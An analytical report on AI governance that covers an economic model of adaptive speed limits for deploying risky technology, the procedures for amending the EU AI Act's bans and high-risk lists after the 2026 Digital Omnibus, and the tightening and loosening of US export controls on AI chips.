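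The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. Society's payoff in each period, v, is zero at level zero. It rises with the level if the technology is good and falls if it is bad. The firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. Because g is convex, the firm gives more weight to gains relative to losses than society does. For example, the firm might keep all of the gains but pay for only a tenth of the harm.

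What the firm knows depends on both the level and the date, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. The two kinds of learning can interact. For example, a side effect of a small trial may become visible only after enough time has passed. The regulator can impose charges that depend on what the firm has done so far and on what the regulator itself knows, and an infinite charge amounts to a ban. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how strongly it favours risk. It therefore looks for the scheme of charges, φ, with the best worst case:

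max over φ, min over what the firm learns and over g, of E[Σ β^(t−1) × V(μₜ, ℓₜ)]

Here ℓₜ is the level the firm chooses in period t under the scheme, and μₜ is the firm's estimate of the probability that the technology is good (for Gans, μ was the probability of harm). V is society's expected payoff given that estimate, and β is the discount factor.

The solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. It lets the firm expand up to that level free of charge and forbids anything higher. The limit depends on what the regulator has learned so far. For example, a regulator might plan to allow 10,000 users this month and 100,000 next month, but keep the limit at 10,000 if the first users report serious problems.

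The limit in force can rise but never falls. Lowering it would achieve nothing in the model, because the firm cannot reduce the level it has already reached. The regulator is cautious only in deciding when to raise the limit, and it can cancel any planned increase after bad news, so the permission does not expand automatically. The argument for never lowering the limit does not apply where a regulator can reverse deployment, as it can with an AI model that runs only on the developer's own servers.

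#### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 shows that no other scheme of charges has a better worst case than this speed limit. This holds whether the regulator is unsure only about what the firm will learn or also about the firm's preferences.

The first half of the proof limits how well any scheme can do in the worst case. The firm may know no more than the regulator does. If so, its choices use only the regulator's information, and no scheme can do better than a regulator who runs the technology directly.

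The other half shows that the speed limit always reaches that ceiling. If the firm goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets what direct control would have given it. If the firm goes more slowly, it must have a reason, such as bad news that the regulator has not seen. Since the firm is less worried about harm than society is, any reason that makes the firm slow down would also make society want it to. Suppose the firm that pays for a tenth of the harm has a technology that yields 3 if good and costs society 20 if bad. Society would want to stop if the probability of harm exceeded 13 per cent, but the firm would not stop voluntarily until it exceeded 60 per cent, when stopping would already be better for society.

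Society's expected gain from a lower level is at least 1/g′(0) times the firm's gain, where g′(0) is the slope of g just above zero. Later periods are the hard part of the proof, because going slowly today also keeps open the option of staying at a low level tomorrow. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the comparison also holds for the value of this option.

#### Theorem 2

Other schemes can match the speed limit's worst case. For example, a regulator could keep the same limit but subsidize the firm for reaching it. Theorem 2 shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of these schemes that is time-consistent. A scheme is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where it could replace the rest of it with an alternative that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some.

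A scheme with the best worst case must forbid everything above the limit, and must not make reaching the limit more expensive for the firm than staying below it. The scheme can still include subsidies, but a subsidy can persuade a firm with bad news to expand anyway. When payment is due, the regulator would prefer to cancel the subsidy, because a firm with private reasons for caution would then stop earlier, which benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this argument backwards from the last period, which removes every such incentive and leaves only the limit.

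Unlike Kydland and Prescott's government on the flood plain, a regulator that sets an adaptive speed limit has no good reason to abandon its announced policy later, so it does not need a law that binds it to that policy. But Theorem 2 assumes that the regulator wants what society wants, so it does not apply to a regulator that raises the limit early to please the industry.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the case where a bad technology can become good over time, for instance because researchers find ways to make it safe. They assume that this is no easier at higher levels. The regulator then has another reason to go slowly, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best scheme and the only time-consistent one.

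### Slow regulators and foreign rivals

The theorems assume that the regulator can change the limit in the same period it learns something. If revision takes time, it matters whether planned increases go ahead unless officials stop them or only once officials approve them. Suppose the permitted level doubles every three months by default. If halting the increases takes six months, a developer can quadruple its scale after the regulator recognises the danger. If it takes 24 months, the developer can multiply its scale by 256, and in the model nobody can undo that expansion. Requiring approval for each increase avoids this, but a slow regulator then also holds back safe technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not analyse either arrangement, and they leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them.

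They also model only one firm, so going slowly never lets a foreign competitor take the lead. If a rival country develops the same technology regardless, a domestic limit sacrifices more and prevents less harm. But a rival that expands first may provide evidence that the domestic regulator could otherwise get only by taking the risk itself.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) represents competition from a rival as a deadline. Gan's scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The regulator therefore promises that no milestone in AI development will arrive more than 12 months late, and that the risk of catastrophe will stay below roughly 1 per cent a month. No rule can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan inferred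 from the group's judgments.

If productivity is somewhat higher than this minimum, one policy that can keep both promises is to do safety research first and then resume development. At the lowest productivity for which Gan shows that this works, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The 75 per cent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, not from a measurement. Gan also represents the rival only as a fixed date, whereas a real rival might speed up or slow down in response to the leader's rules.

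## Which parts of the EU AI Act can change quickly?

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator adjusts its limit as soon as it learns something. Under the EU AI Act, how officials can respond to new evidence depends on which part of the Act it concerns. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can add or lift a ban. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change parts of the list of "high-risk" uses, which the Act allows under conditions. On paper, the conditions can therefore change faster than the bans. In practice, Parliament and the Council have already added two bans, while the Commission had not changed the high-risk list by the end of July 2026.

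### What "high-risk" means

Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices, such as indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases. A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

High-risk AI systems, unlike banned ones, are legal as long as they meet the Act's requirements. An employer may use AI to filter job applications, for example, and a bank may use it to assess people's creditworthiness. The system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The provider must also check that the system meets these requirements before selling it. Among the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor,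 so in most cases the provider doesn't need anyone else's approval before the sale.

High-risk status is therefore a conditional permission. Adding a use to the high-risk list tightens the rules and removing one loosens them, but neither changes whether the use is legal. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that a system can stay on the market, because authorities can act against a compliant system that proves dangerous.

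A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, covered by a law listed in Annex I. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

Uses that the Act does not mention are allowed, so the EU's speed in tightening matters more here than its speed in loosening.

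### Why the Commission cannot amend the bans

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) limits delegated acts to "non-essential elements" of a law. Legislators must decide the essential elements themselves and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power they delegate.

The Treaty does not define what makes an element essential, but the EU Court of Justice gave some guidance in a 2012 case about patrols at sea borders. It held that the legislature itself must make political choices that require weighing conflicting interests. The court also considered how seriously the rules could interfere with fundamental rights.

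A ban on an AI practice fits this description well. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which added the two new bans, acknowledges in its preamble that they interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It justifies them as protecting the rights of people harmed by the banned systems. Article 97 of the Act lists every provision the Commission may change by delegated act, and Article 5, which contains the bans, is not among them. Nobody knows whether the Treaty would allow a narrower power, such as extending a ban to a close variant of a banned practice, because the Act creates no such power for a court to examine.

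The legislators made the main political choices about the high-risk list when they fixed its eight areas and the level of risk that justifies a listing. The Commission applies those choices to particular uses. It could list a new kind of recruitment software, because employment is one of the areas. Adding an area takes legislation, so the Commission could not list AI companions for making users emotionally dependent unless the use fell within an existing area.

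The following table is based on the text of the amended Act in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Part of the Act | Who can change it | Test for tightening | Test for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans (Article 5) | Parliament and Council | None beyond passing a law | None beyond passing a law |
| The eight high-risk areas (Annex III) | Parliament and Council | None beyond passing a law | None beyond passing a law |
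| Uses within those areas (Annex III) | Commission | Risk at least equal to that of uses already listed | No significant risk remains, and overall protection does not fall |
| Exemptions for harmless systems (Article 6) | Commission | Evidence that protection requires it | Evidence that harmless systems exist, and overall protection does not fall |
| List of product laws (Annex I) | Parliament and Council | None beyond passing a law | None beyond passing a law |
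| Start dates (Article 113) | Parliament and Council | None beyond passing a law | None beyond passing a law |

The bans are therefore a frozen list. The Commission has several other delegated powers, including one over the compute threshold in Article 51.

### How a delegated act takes effect

Before it adopts a delegated act, the Commission consults experts chosen by the member states. It then notifies Parliament and the Council, and either of them can block the act within three months or extend this period by another three. An addition to the high-risk list could therefore take effect about three months after the Commission adopts it, or about six months if the period is extended.

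A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council blocks it. Under Article 290, Parliament can do so only by a majority of all its members, which means 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority. A member of Parliament's absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against blocking the act.

Some EU laws let an urgent delegated act take effect at once and allow objections afterwards, but Article 97 does not. The wait can be shortened only if Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission that they will not object. These steps are the same whether the Commission wants to tighten or loosen the rules.

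Most of the Commission's delegated powers last for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on them at least nine months before the term ends. They then renew for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of the term. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid.

If the Commission's power over the high-risk list expired, the list itself would stay in force, unlike a rule with an ordinary sunset clause, but every later addition or removal would need legislation. Either Parliament or the Council could freeze the list in this way on its own.

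### Adding a high-risk use is easier than removing one

The Commission follows the same procedure to add or remove a use, but Article 7 sets a different test for each. To add a use, the Commission must show that the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the systems already on the list. To remove one, it must show that the system no longer poses any significant risk and that the removal doesn't reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

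Suppose risks are scored from 0 to 10, every use on the list scores at least 6, and a risk becomes significant at 3. The Commission could not add a new use that scores 5. But if better technology lowered the risk of a listed use from 6 to 5, the Commission could not remove that use either. The list would treat two equally risky uses differently because of their history. One advantage is that a use near the threshold would not move on and off the list with each new study. The Act does not assign such scores or specify whether the Commission should compare a new use with the least risky one on the list or with a typical one.

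How much the overall-protection test adds depends on how strictly one reads it. Removing a use always removes some duties, so on a strict reading the Commission could hardly ever do so unless another law provided similar protection. On a lenient reading, removing duties from a system that poses no significant risk does not reduce anyone's protection, so the test adds little. A company that sells a product of the removed kind, or a person affected by such a product, might one day ask a court to choose between these readings.

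Article 7 also covers "modifying" a use, which must meet the same test as adding one. That test suits changes that widen a use but is a poor guide to changes that narrow one, because its only criterion is whether the systems are risky enough to belong on the list.

The Commission judges risk by eleven criteria, which cover benefits as well as harms. It does not have to wait for an accident, because significant concerns about likely harm also count. It must also consider whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, which gives the Commission a reason for caution similar to the one in Arrow and Fisher's model.

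#### Exemptions

Some systems serve a use in Annex III but have little influence on the decisions that matter. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk if it meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result;
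- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption, and has to document the reasons and register the system.

The Commission can change the four conditions by delegated act, and here too the Act favours tightening. Under Article 6(6), the Commission "is empowered" to loosen the rules by adding or modifying conditions if concrete and reliable evidence shows that the high-risk list catches harmless systems. Under Article 6(7), it "shall" tighten them by deleting a condition if equally good evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Article 6(8) adds that no change may reduce overall protection. The duty to tighten is weaker than it looks, because it has no deadline and the Commission is the first to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

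The 2026 amendment added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission use delegated acts to reduce the high-risk duties for AI in products such as toys and medical devices, if other EU law protects people at least as well. Again, the changes must not lower overall protection. But the Commission has to adopt these acts by 2 August 2027, whereas no deadline applies to its powers over Annex III or the exemptions.

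### Regular reviews

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess each year whether the high-risk list or the list of bans needs amending, and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider whether the EU should add to the eight areas or widen them. A broader evaluation of the Act is due by August 2029.

These reviews don't change the law by themselves. If the Commission found that the EU needed a new ban, it would still have to propose legislation. The annual review also ends when the delegated powers end, although the bans never depended on those powers. If Parliament revoked the power to amend Annex III, the Commission would no longer have to review Article 5 each year.

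The Act also requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, to develop a method for evaluating risk, which is meant to guide decisions about adding new systems to the lists. Article 112 does not mention a method for removing systems from them.

### The Digital Omnibus

These arrangements were first tested before most of the high-risk duties had begun to apply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was a bill to amend the Act and postpone those duties. Its main argument was that the technical standards showing companies how to comply, the national authorities and the assessors were all behind schedule.

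*Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) compares the early positions of the three institutions, and the law firm Cooley describes the final law. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its position |
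| 18 March 2026 | Two parliamentary committees adopt their report |
| 26 March 2026 | The full Parliament adopts its position |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the agreed text |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts it |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the regulation |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force |
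| 2 December 2026 | The new bans start to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

The Omnibus postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months from 2 August 2026, and the Annex I duties by 12 months from 2 August 2027. It became law only six days before the Annex III duties would have started.

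The procedure took a little over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The new bans first appeared in the Council's position in March and applied less than nine months later. A delegated act could have been faster, but perhaps not by much. The objection period alone can last six months, and the Commission also needs time to collect evidence and consult experts.

This is only one case, and the circumstances were unusual. Nearly everyone involved wanted to finish before August, when the original duties would have started. In general only the Commission can propose EU legislation, so Parliament and the Council usually cannot start a bill to ban something themselves. But the Commission had already reopened the Act to loosen it, so Parliament and the Council could use the same bill to tighten it. A bill containing only a new ban would have no such deadline, and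 the Commission might never propose it.

### Who added the bans?

The Commission's proposal included neither of the new bans. The Council's position of 13 March prohibited AI practices that generate sexual or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*, France and Spain had pushed for the ban on sexual deepfakes, with support from Germany and Slovakia. Parliament's committees adopted their own ban on non-consensual sexual content five days later.

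Michael McNamara, one of the two rapporteurs who steered the bill through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release about the final vote, that he was proud that Parliament had fought for the ban. The Council's position came five days before the committees' position, too short a gap to show that the committees copied it. The dates do establish that Parliament and the Council added the bans, not the Commission.

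One ban covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system intended to make either kind of material. It also may not sell one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material, unless the system has adequate safeguards. A person or organisation that uses an AI system breaks either ban only by using it to make such material.

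### How a ban can change without an amendment

The effect of the ban on sexual deepfakes can change even if its wording doesn't. According to the preamble to the European Union's Omnibus, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. As filters improve, a provider that keeps its old ones may breach the ban even though legislators haven't amended it.

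The Commission also publishes guidelines on the bans and can update them whenever it thinks this necessary. Parliament and the Council have no set period in which to object. But guidelines only explain the Act, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what a ban means, so the Commission cannot use them to create or lift a ban.

Member states can adjust one of the bans themselves. Article 5 prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for certain purposes, such as finding missing persons, preventing terrorist attacks and locating people suspected of serious crimes. These exceptions apply only in countries whose law authorises them. A national parliament can therefore grant or withdraw this permission, or set stricter rules, but it may not go beyond the exceptions in the Act.

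Where such use is legal, police normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without it if they apply within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

### The rejected proposal for flexible start dates

The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start after it had formally decided that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available, rather than on fixed new dates. Companies would then have had a transition period, longer for AI in products. Without such a decision, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

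The Council and Parliament both preferred a fixed timetable, and they used the Commission's two final dates. The rejected version would have let the Commission tighten the rules by starting the duties before those dates, but not postpone the duties beyond them.

Fixed dates make planning easier. A company that sells recruitment software knows when it has to comply, without having to guess when the Commission will declare the standards ready. The Commission's version would also have put the Commission in the awkward position of judging whether preparations for which it was partly responsible had gone far enough. But with fixed dates, the duties cannot start early if the standards are finished early. If the standards are late again, only another law can postpone the duties, and the companies that asked for the Omnibus could ask for a second one.

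### Has the Commission used its powers over the high-risk list?

Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act, dated 30 July 2026, shows no delegated act amending the uses in Annex III. The Commission may not yet be able to adopt one, because Articles 6 and 7, which give it powers over the list and the exemptions, are in the same part of the Act as the duties that the Omnibus postponed. The annotated *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu accordingly gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the article comes into force for Annex III.

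The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, and it may also have postponed the Commission's power to extend them to new uses. It exempted Article 6(5), which deals with guidelines, from the delay, but did not exempt the delegated powers. One objection is that Article 97 grants these powers from 1 August 2024, for a first term of five years. If the delay applies to them anyway, only about 20 months of that term would remain when they became usable.

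The faster of the two procedures is currently unavailable, but this matters less in practice than it might seem, because even if the Commission could list a new use today, the listing would impose no duties before December 2027. Until then, the EU can respond to a dangerous new use of AI by passing a ban or applying its other laws, but it cannot quickly impose the Act's high-risk conditions.

### Criticism of the Omnibus

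*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by the digital rights network EDRi and groups including Amnesty International and Access Now, urged members of Parliament to reject the whole amendment. It objected mainly that the Commission had reopened the Act before important parts of it had begun to apply. If powerful actors can get safeguards changed whenever they complain, EDRi argued, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena".

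EDRi pointed to machinery as an example. After pressure from industry and the German government, the legislators removed AI in machinery from most of the Act's direct high-risk requirements and left it to separate machinery rules. The Commission must now add comparable requirements to those rules by August 2028. EDRi feared that product safety rules would not deal properly with problems such as worker surveillance.

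The European Commission had described its amendments as "technical in nature". It believed they would help implement rules that legislators had already agreed, without lowering protection, and it saw no policy options worth comparing in an impact assessment. It had held several consultations and estimated that the changes could save between €297 million and €433 million. The rapporteurs defended the result in more political terms. Arba Kokalari said Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and reducing red tape. McNamara said the Omnibus provided legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure.

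The Commission's strongest argument is that standards were missing, so companies would have had to prove compliance without agreed benchmarks. EDRi responded by calling for better guidance and more resources for the authorities instead. The description of the changes as technical referred to the November 2025 proposal, so it cannot justify the machinery change or the new bans, which came later. A 16-month delay is also unlikely to seem technical to a job applicant whom an unregulated system rejects in the meantime.

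Parliament and the Council did not accept every loosening the Commission wanted. The Commission had proposed that providers who consider their systems exempt under Article 6(3) should no longer have to register them in a public database. The legislators kept the duty to register but reduced the information that providers must supply. EDRi welcomed keeping the duty but criticised the reduction in information.

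#### The procedure for new bans

EDRi agreed that sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material cause serious harm, but it objected to how the legislators had banned them. The Act already had a procedure for reconsidering its bans, the annual review under Article 112. EDRi thought the legislators had avoided proper consultation, especially with the people most affected, by adding bans to a bill meant to simplify the Act. It warned that vague wording could lead companies to remove lawful content, including sexual health information and material made by consenting adults. It also noted that the legislators had done nothing about other gaps, such as the use of emotion recognition by police and migration authorities.

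A ban needs legislation, so Parliament and the Council would have had to vote even after a review under Article 112. The legislators skipped the assessment that the Commission would have made before the bill, which matters because a badly drafted ban is hard to correct once it is in Article 5. But the review also depends on the Commission's willingness to act on its findings, and its proposal in November had contained no ban. Waiting for the regular procedure might have produced better wording, or nothing for another year.

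EDRi was more worried that any political majority could use the same shortcut. The Omnibus partly supports this concern, since a single bill loosened the high-risk rules and tightened the bans. Requiring legislation to change a rule protects it from officials, but not from a majority that has decided to change it.

### Systems already on the market

The Act treats existing systems differently depending on whether it bans them or attaches conditions to them. The new bans apply to every system from 2 December 2026, including those already on sale. The high-risk duties mostly apply only to new systems. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly.

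This grandfathering covers a type and model of system, not just the individual copies already sold. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027, it can keep selling it to other employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A competitor that launches a similar product in January 2028 has to comply from the first sale.

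The original cut-off date for this exemption was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus tied the cut-off to the new start dates, which gave providers of Annex III systems 16 more months to qualify. EDRi called this a counterproductive incentive to release systems before the deadline. The strength of that incentive depends on how long a company can sell AI software without changing it significantly. A product that needs a new underlying model every year will soon lose its exemption, but one that can stay the same may keep it for much longer. Its provider has a reason to avoid improvements, including ones that would make the product safer.

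Other existing systems have deadlines instead of an open-ended exemption:

| Existing system | Deadline for compliance |
|---|---|
| Generative AI on the market before 2 August 2026 (machine-readable marking of its output) | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| AI in certain large EU databases, if in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

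Grandfathering also limits what the Commission can achieve with a delegated act. Suppose a company starts selling a system in 2027 whose use is not listed in Annex III, and the Commission adds that use in 2029 after discovering that it is dangerous. Taken literally, Article 111(2) would still exempt the system, because it was on the market before December 2027 and its design has not changed. The stricter rules would cover new systems of this kind but not the one that prompted the change. The EU would have to pass a ban to reach that system through Article 5.

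## Do US export controls tighten more easily than they loosen?

In the EU, only Parliament and the Council can add or lift a ban on an AI practice. In the United States, officials can change most rules on exporting AI chips without a vote in Congress, sometimes within days. Two of the US lists of companies are formally easier to tighten than to loosen. But the most important chip controls are separate from those lists, and in 2025 and 2026 the government loosened them about as readily as it tightened them.

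### How one dissenter decides a vote

The End-User Review Committee manages both lists. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. The committee can add a company to the Entity List or withdraw validated end-user status by majority vote, but it must be unanimous to remove a company from that list or grant the status. Since October 2024, data centres in some countries have also been able to apply for validated end-user status. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded* explains that US companies can ship approved items to data centres with this status without a separate licence for each order.

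Suppose the Treasury does not take part, so four departments vote on a proposal.

| Votes for and against | Add to Entity List | Remove from Entity List | Grant validated status | Withdraw validated status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3–1 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 2–2 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The voting rules produce different outcomes only when the vote is 3–1. If Defense is the only department that objects, the other three can add a Chinese chip designer to the list but cannot remove it. Similarly, they can revoke a data centre's validated status over Defense's objection, but cannot grant it.

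Requiring unanimity can make approval much less likely even when most officials agree. If each department independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, at least three would support it 82 per cent of the time, but all four only 41 per cent. Real departments are not independent, because their heads all serve the same president.

The asymmetry is also weaker on appeal, since the bodies above the committee do not have to be unanimous. Three departments that want to remove a company can therefore overrule the fourth, if they think the company is worth an appeal. The unanimity rule probably hurts obscure companies most, since no department has much reason to appeal on their behalf.

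### Getting off the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities* (2008) set up the present system. The committee may list a foreign company if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable cause to believe that it threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. The company need not have broken any US law, and a significant risk that it will become involved in activities against those interests is enough. The bureau kept the criteria broad because it thought nobody could describe in advance every act that might harm those interests. This reasoning is close to von Wright's argument that nobody can list all possible acts.

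Two commenters on the draft wanted BIS to let a company respond before the committee listed it. BIS refused, saying that the company could request removal afterwards and could appeal if the government later denied a licence to ship to it. The company therefore has no right to be heard until the restriction has taken effect.

A company that wants to come off the list must submit a written request in English explaining why. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours, compared with about half an hour for an ordinary licence application. BIS first reviews the request internally, and its guidance gives no time limit for this review. The committee's 30-day limit starts only after the review ends. The company remains listed until the committee approves the removal and BIS publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

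Removal can still be quick. In November 2025 BIS took a Chinese entity off the list in a case involving Arrow Electronics, a US distributor of electronic components. According to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025), BIS let Arrow's business return to normal ten days after the company took action. This case is weak evidence of how long most removals take, because a large US distributor can get officials' attention much more easily than a small foreign company can.

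Removals can happen without a request. In 2008 BIS promised that the committee would review the whole list at least once a year, but the current regulations require only "regular" reviews. These reviews can also lead to additions, because the committee must consider whether to list more of a company's affiliates.

### Private letters and rules without prior comment

BIS can tighten controls on one company without publishing anything by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells an exporter that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer. The committee can choose a letter instead of a public entry on the Entity List. A letter works quickly and can protect secret information, but other exporters may not know about it and may keep selling similar products to the same customer.

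The government can loosen controls privately too, by granting the exporter a licence while leaving the licence requirement in place. A licence is more fragile than the repeal of a rule because it covers only the sales it authorises.

BIS can usually put a rule into effect without asking for comments first. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and then delay the final rule's effective date. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control rules from these requirements, whether the rules tighten or loosen controls.

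BIS has used different procedures to tighten and loosen chip controls. It issued its main chip restrictions as interim final rules, which take effect at once but invite comments afterwards. The 2026 rule that opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China was a final rule with no comment period. Companies can therefore argue for changes to a new restriction, but opponents of a new permission have no similar opportunity.

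### The chip controls since 2022

BIS released its first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with versions for China that computed just as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised these controls a year later. It dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The main threshold was 4,800, with a lower one for chips with high performance for their area. The revised chip controls took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis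 & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Closing the gap in the original rule therefore took more than 13 months, even though BIS did not need Congress or public comments beforehand. Officials first had to notice how companies were getting around the rule and agree on a better measure.

#### The Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and it controlled the export of some model weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* notes that the rule took effect on 13 January, but that companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the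 rule and not enforce it.

The announcement had an immediate practical effect, but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which confused exporters. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to explain that it still required licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out that this requirement dated from November 2023 and had never depended on the Diffusion Rule. Declining to enforce a rule loosens it quickly, but people may then misjudge which other rules still apply.

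#### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped the sales. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia about three months later that it could resume shipments. Officials imposed and relaxed the restriction by contacting the company directly. They could relax it by promising to grant licences, without repealing the licence requirement.

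#### The affiliates rule

On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule that extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company in which they owned at least 50 per cent. In 2008 some exporters had asked BIS to apply each listing only to the companies named in it, and BIS had left the committee to decide about affiliates case by case. Under the new rule, the committee no longer had to vote on each affiliate that met the 50 per cent threshold.

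The expansion of end-user controls for affiliates lasted about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November, after trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. BIS did not consider the comments it had received on the original rule before deciding. China made a matching concession, an extension that Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) links to talks held in September.

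The timing suggests that the US government was using the rule as a bargaining chip. The restriction returns in January unless the government acts, which gives the United States some leverage in negotiations. But a subsidiary of a listed company cannot know whether it will be able to buy US products two months from now.

#### The H200

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 and far exceeds the 2023 threshold. Officials would normally refuse applications to export it to China, a policy called a presumption of denial. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, 38 days later.

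The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 threshold, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials now consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets several conditions:

- sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of the product's sales to US customers, so a company that has sold 400,000 chips in the United States may export up to 200,000;
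- the exports may not delay orders from US customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips;
- the buyer must prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so the chips had to pass through the United States. There, the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

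Legal permission did not produce many sales. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China also restricted imports. It approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

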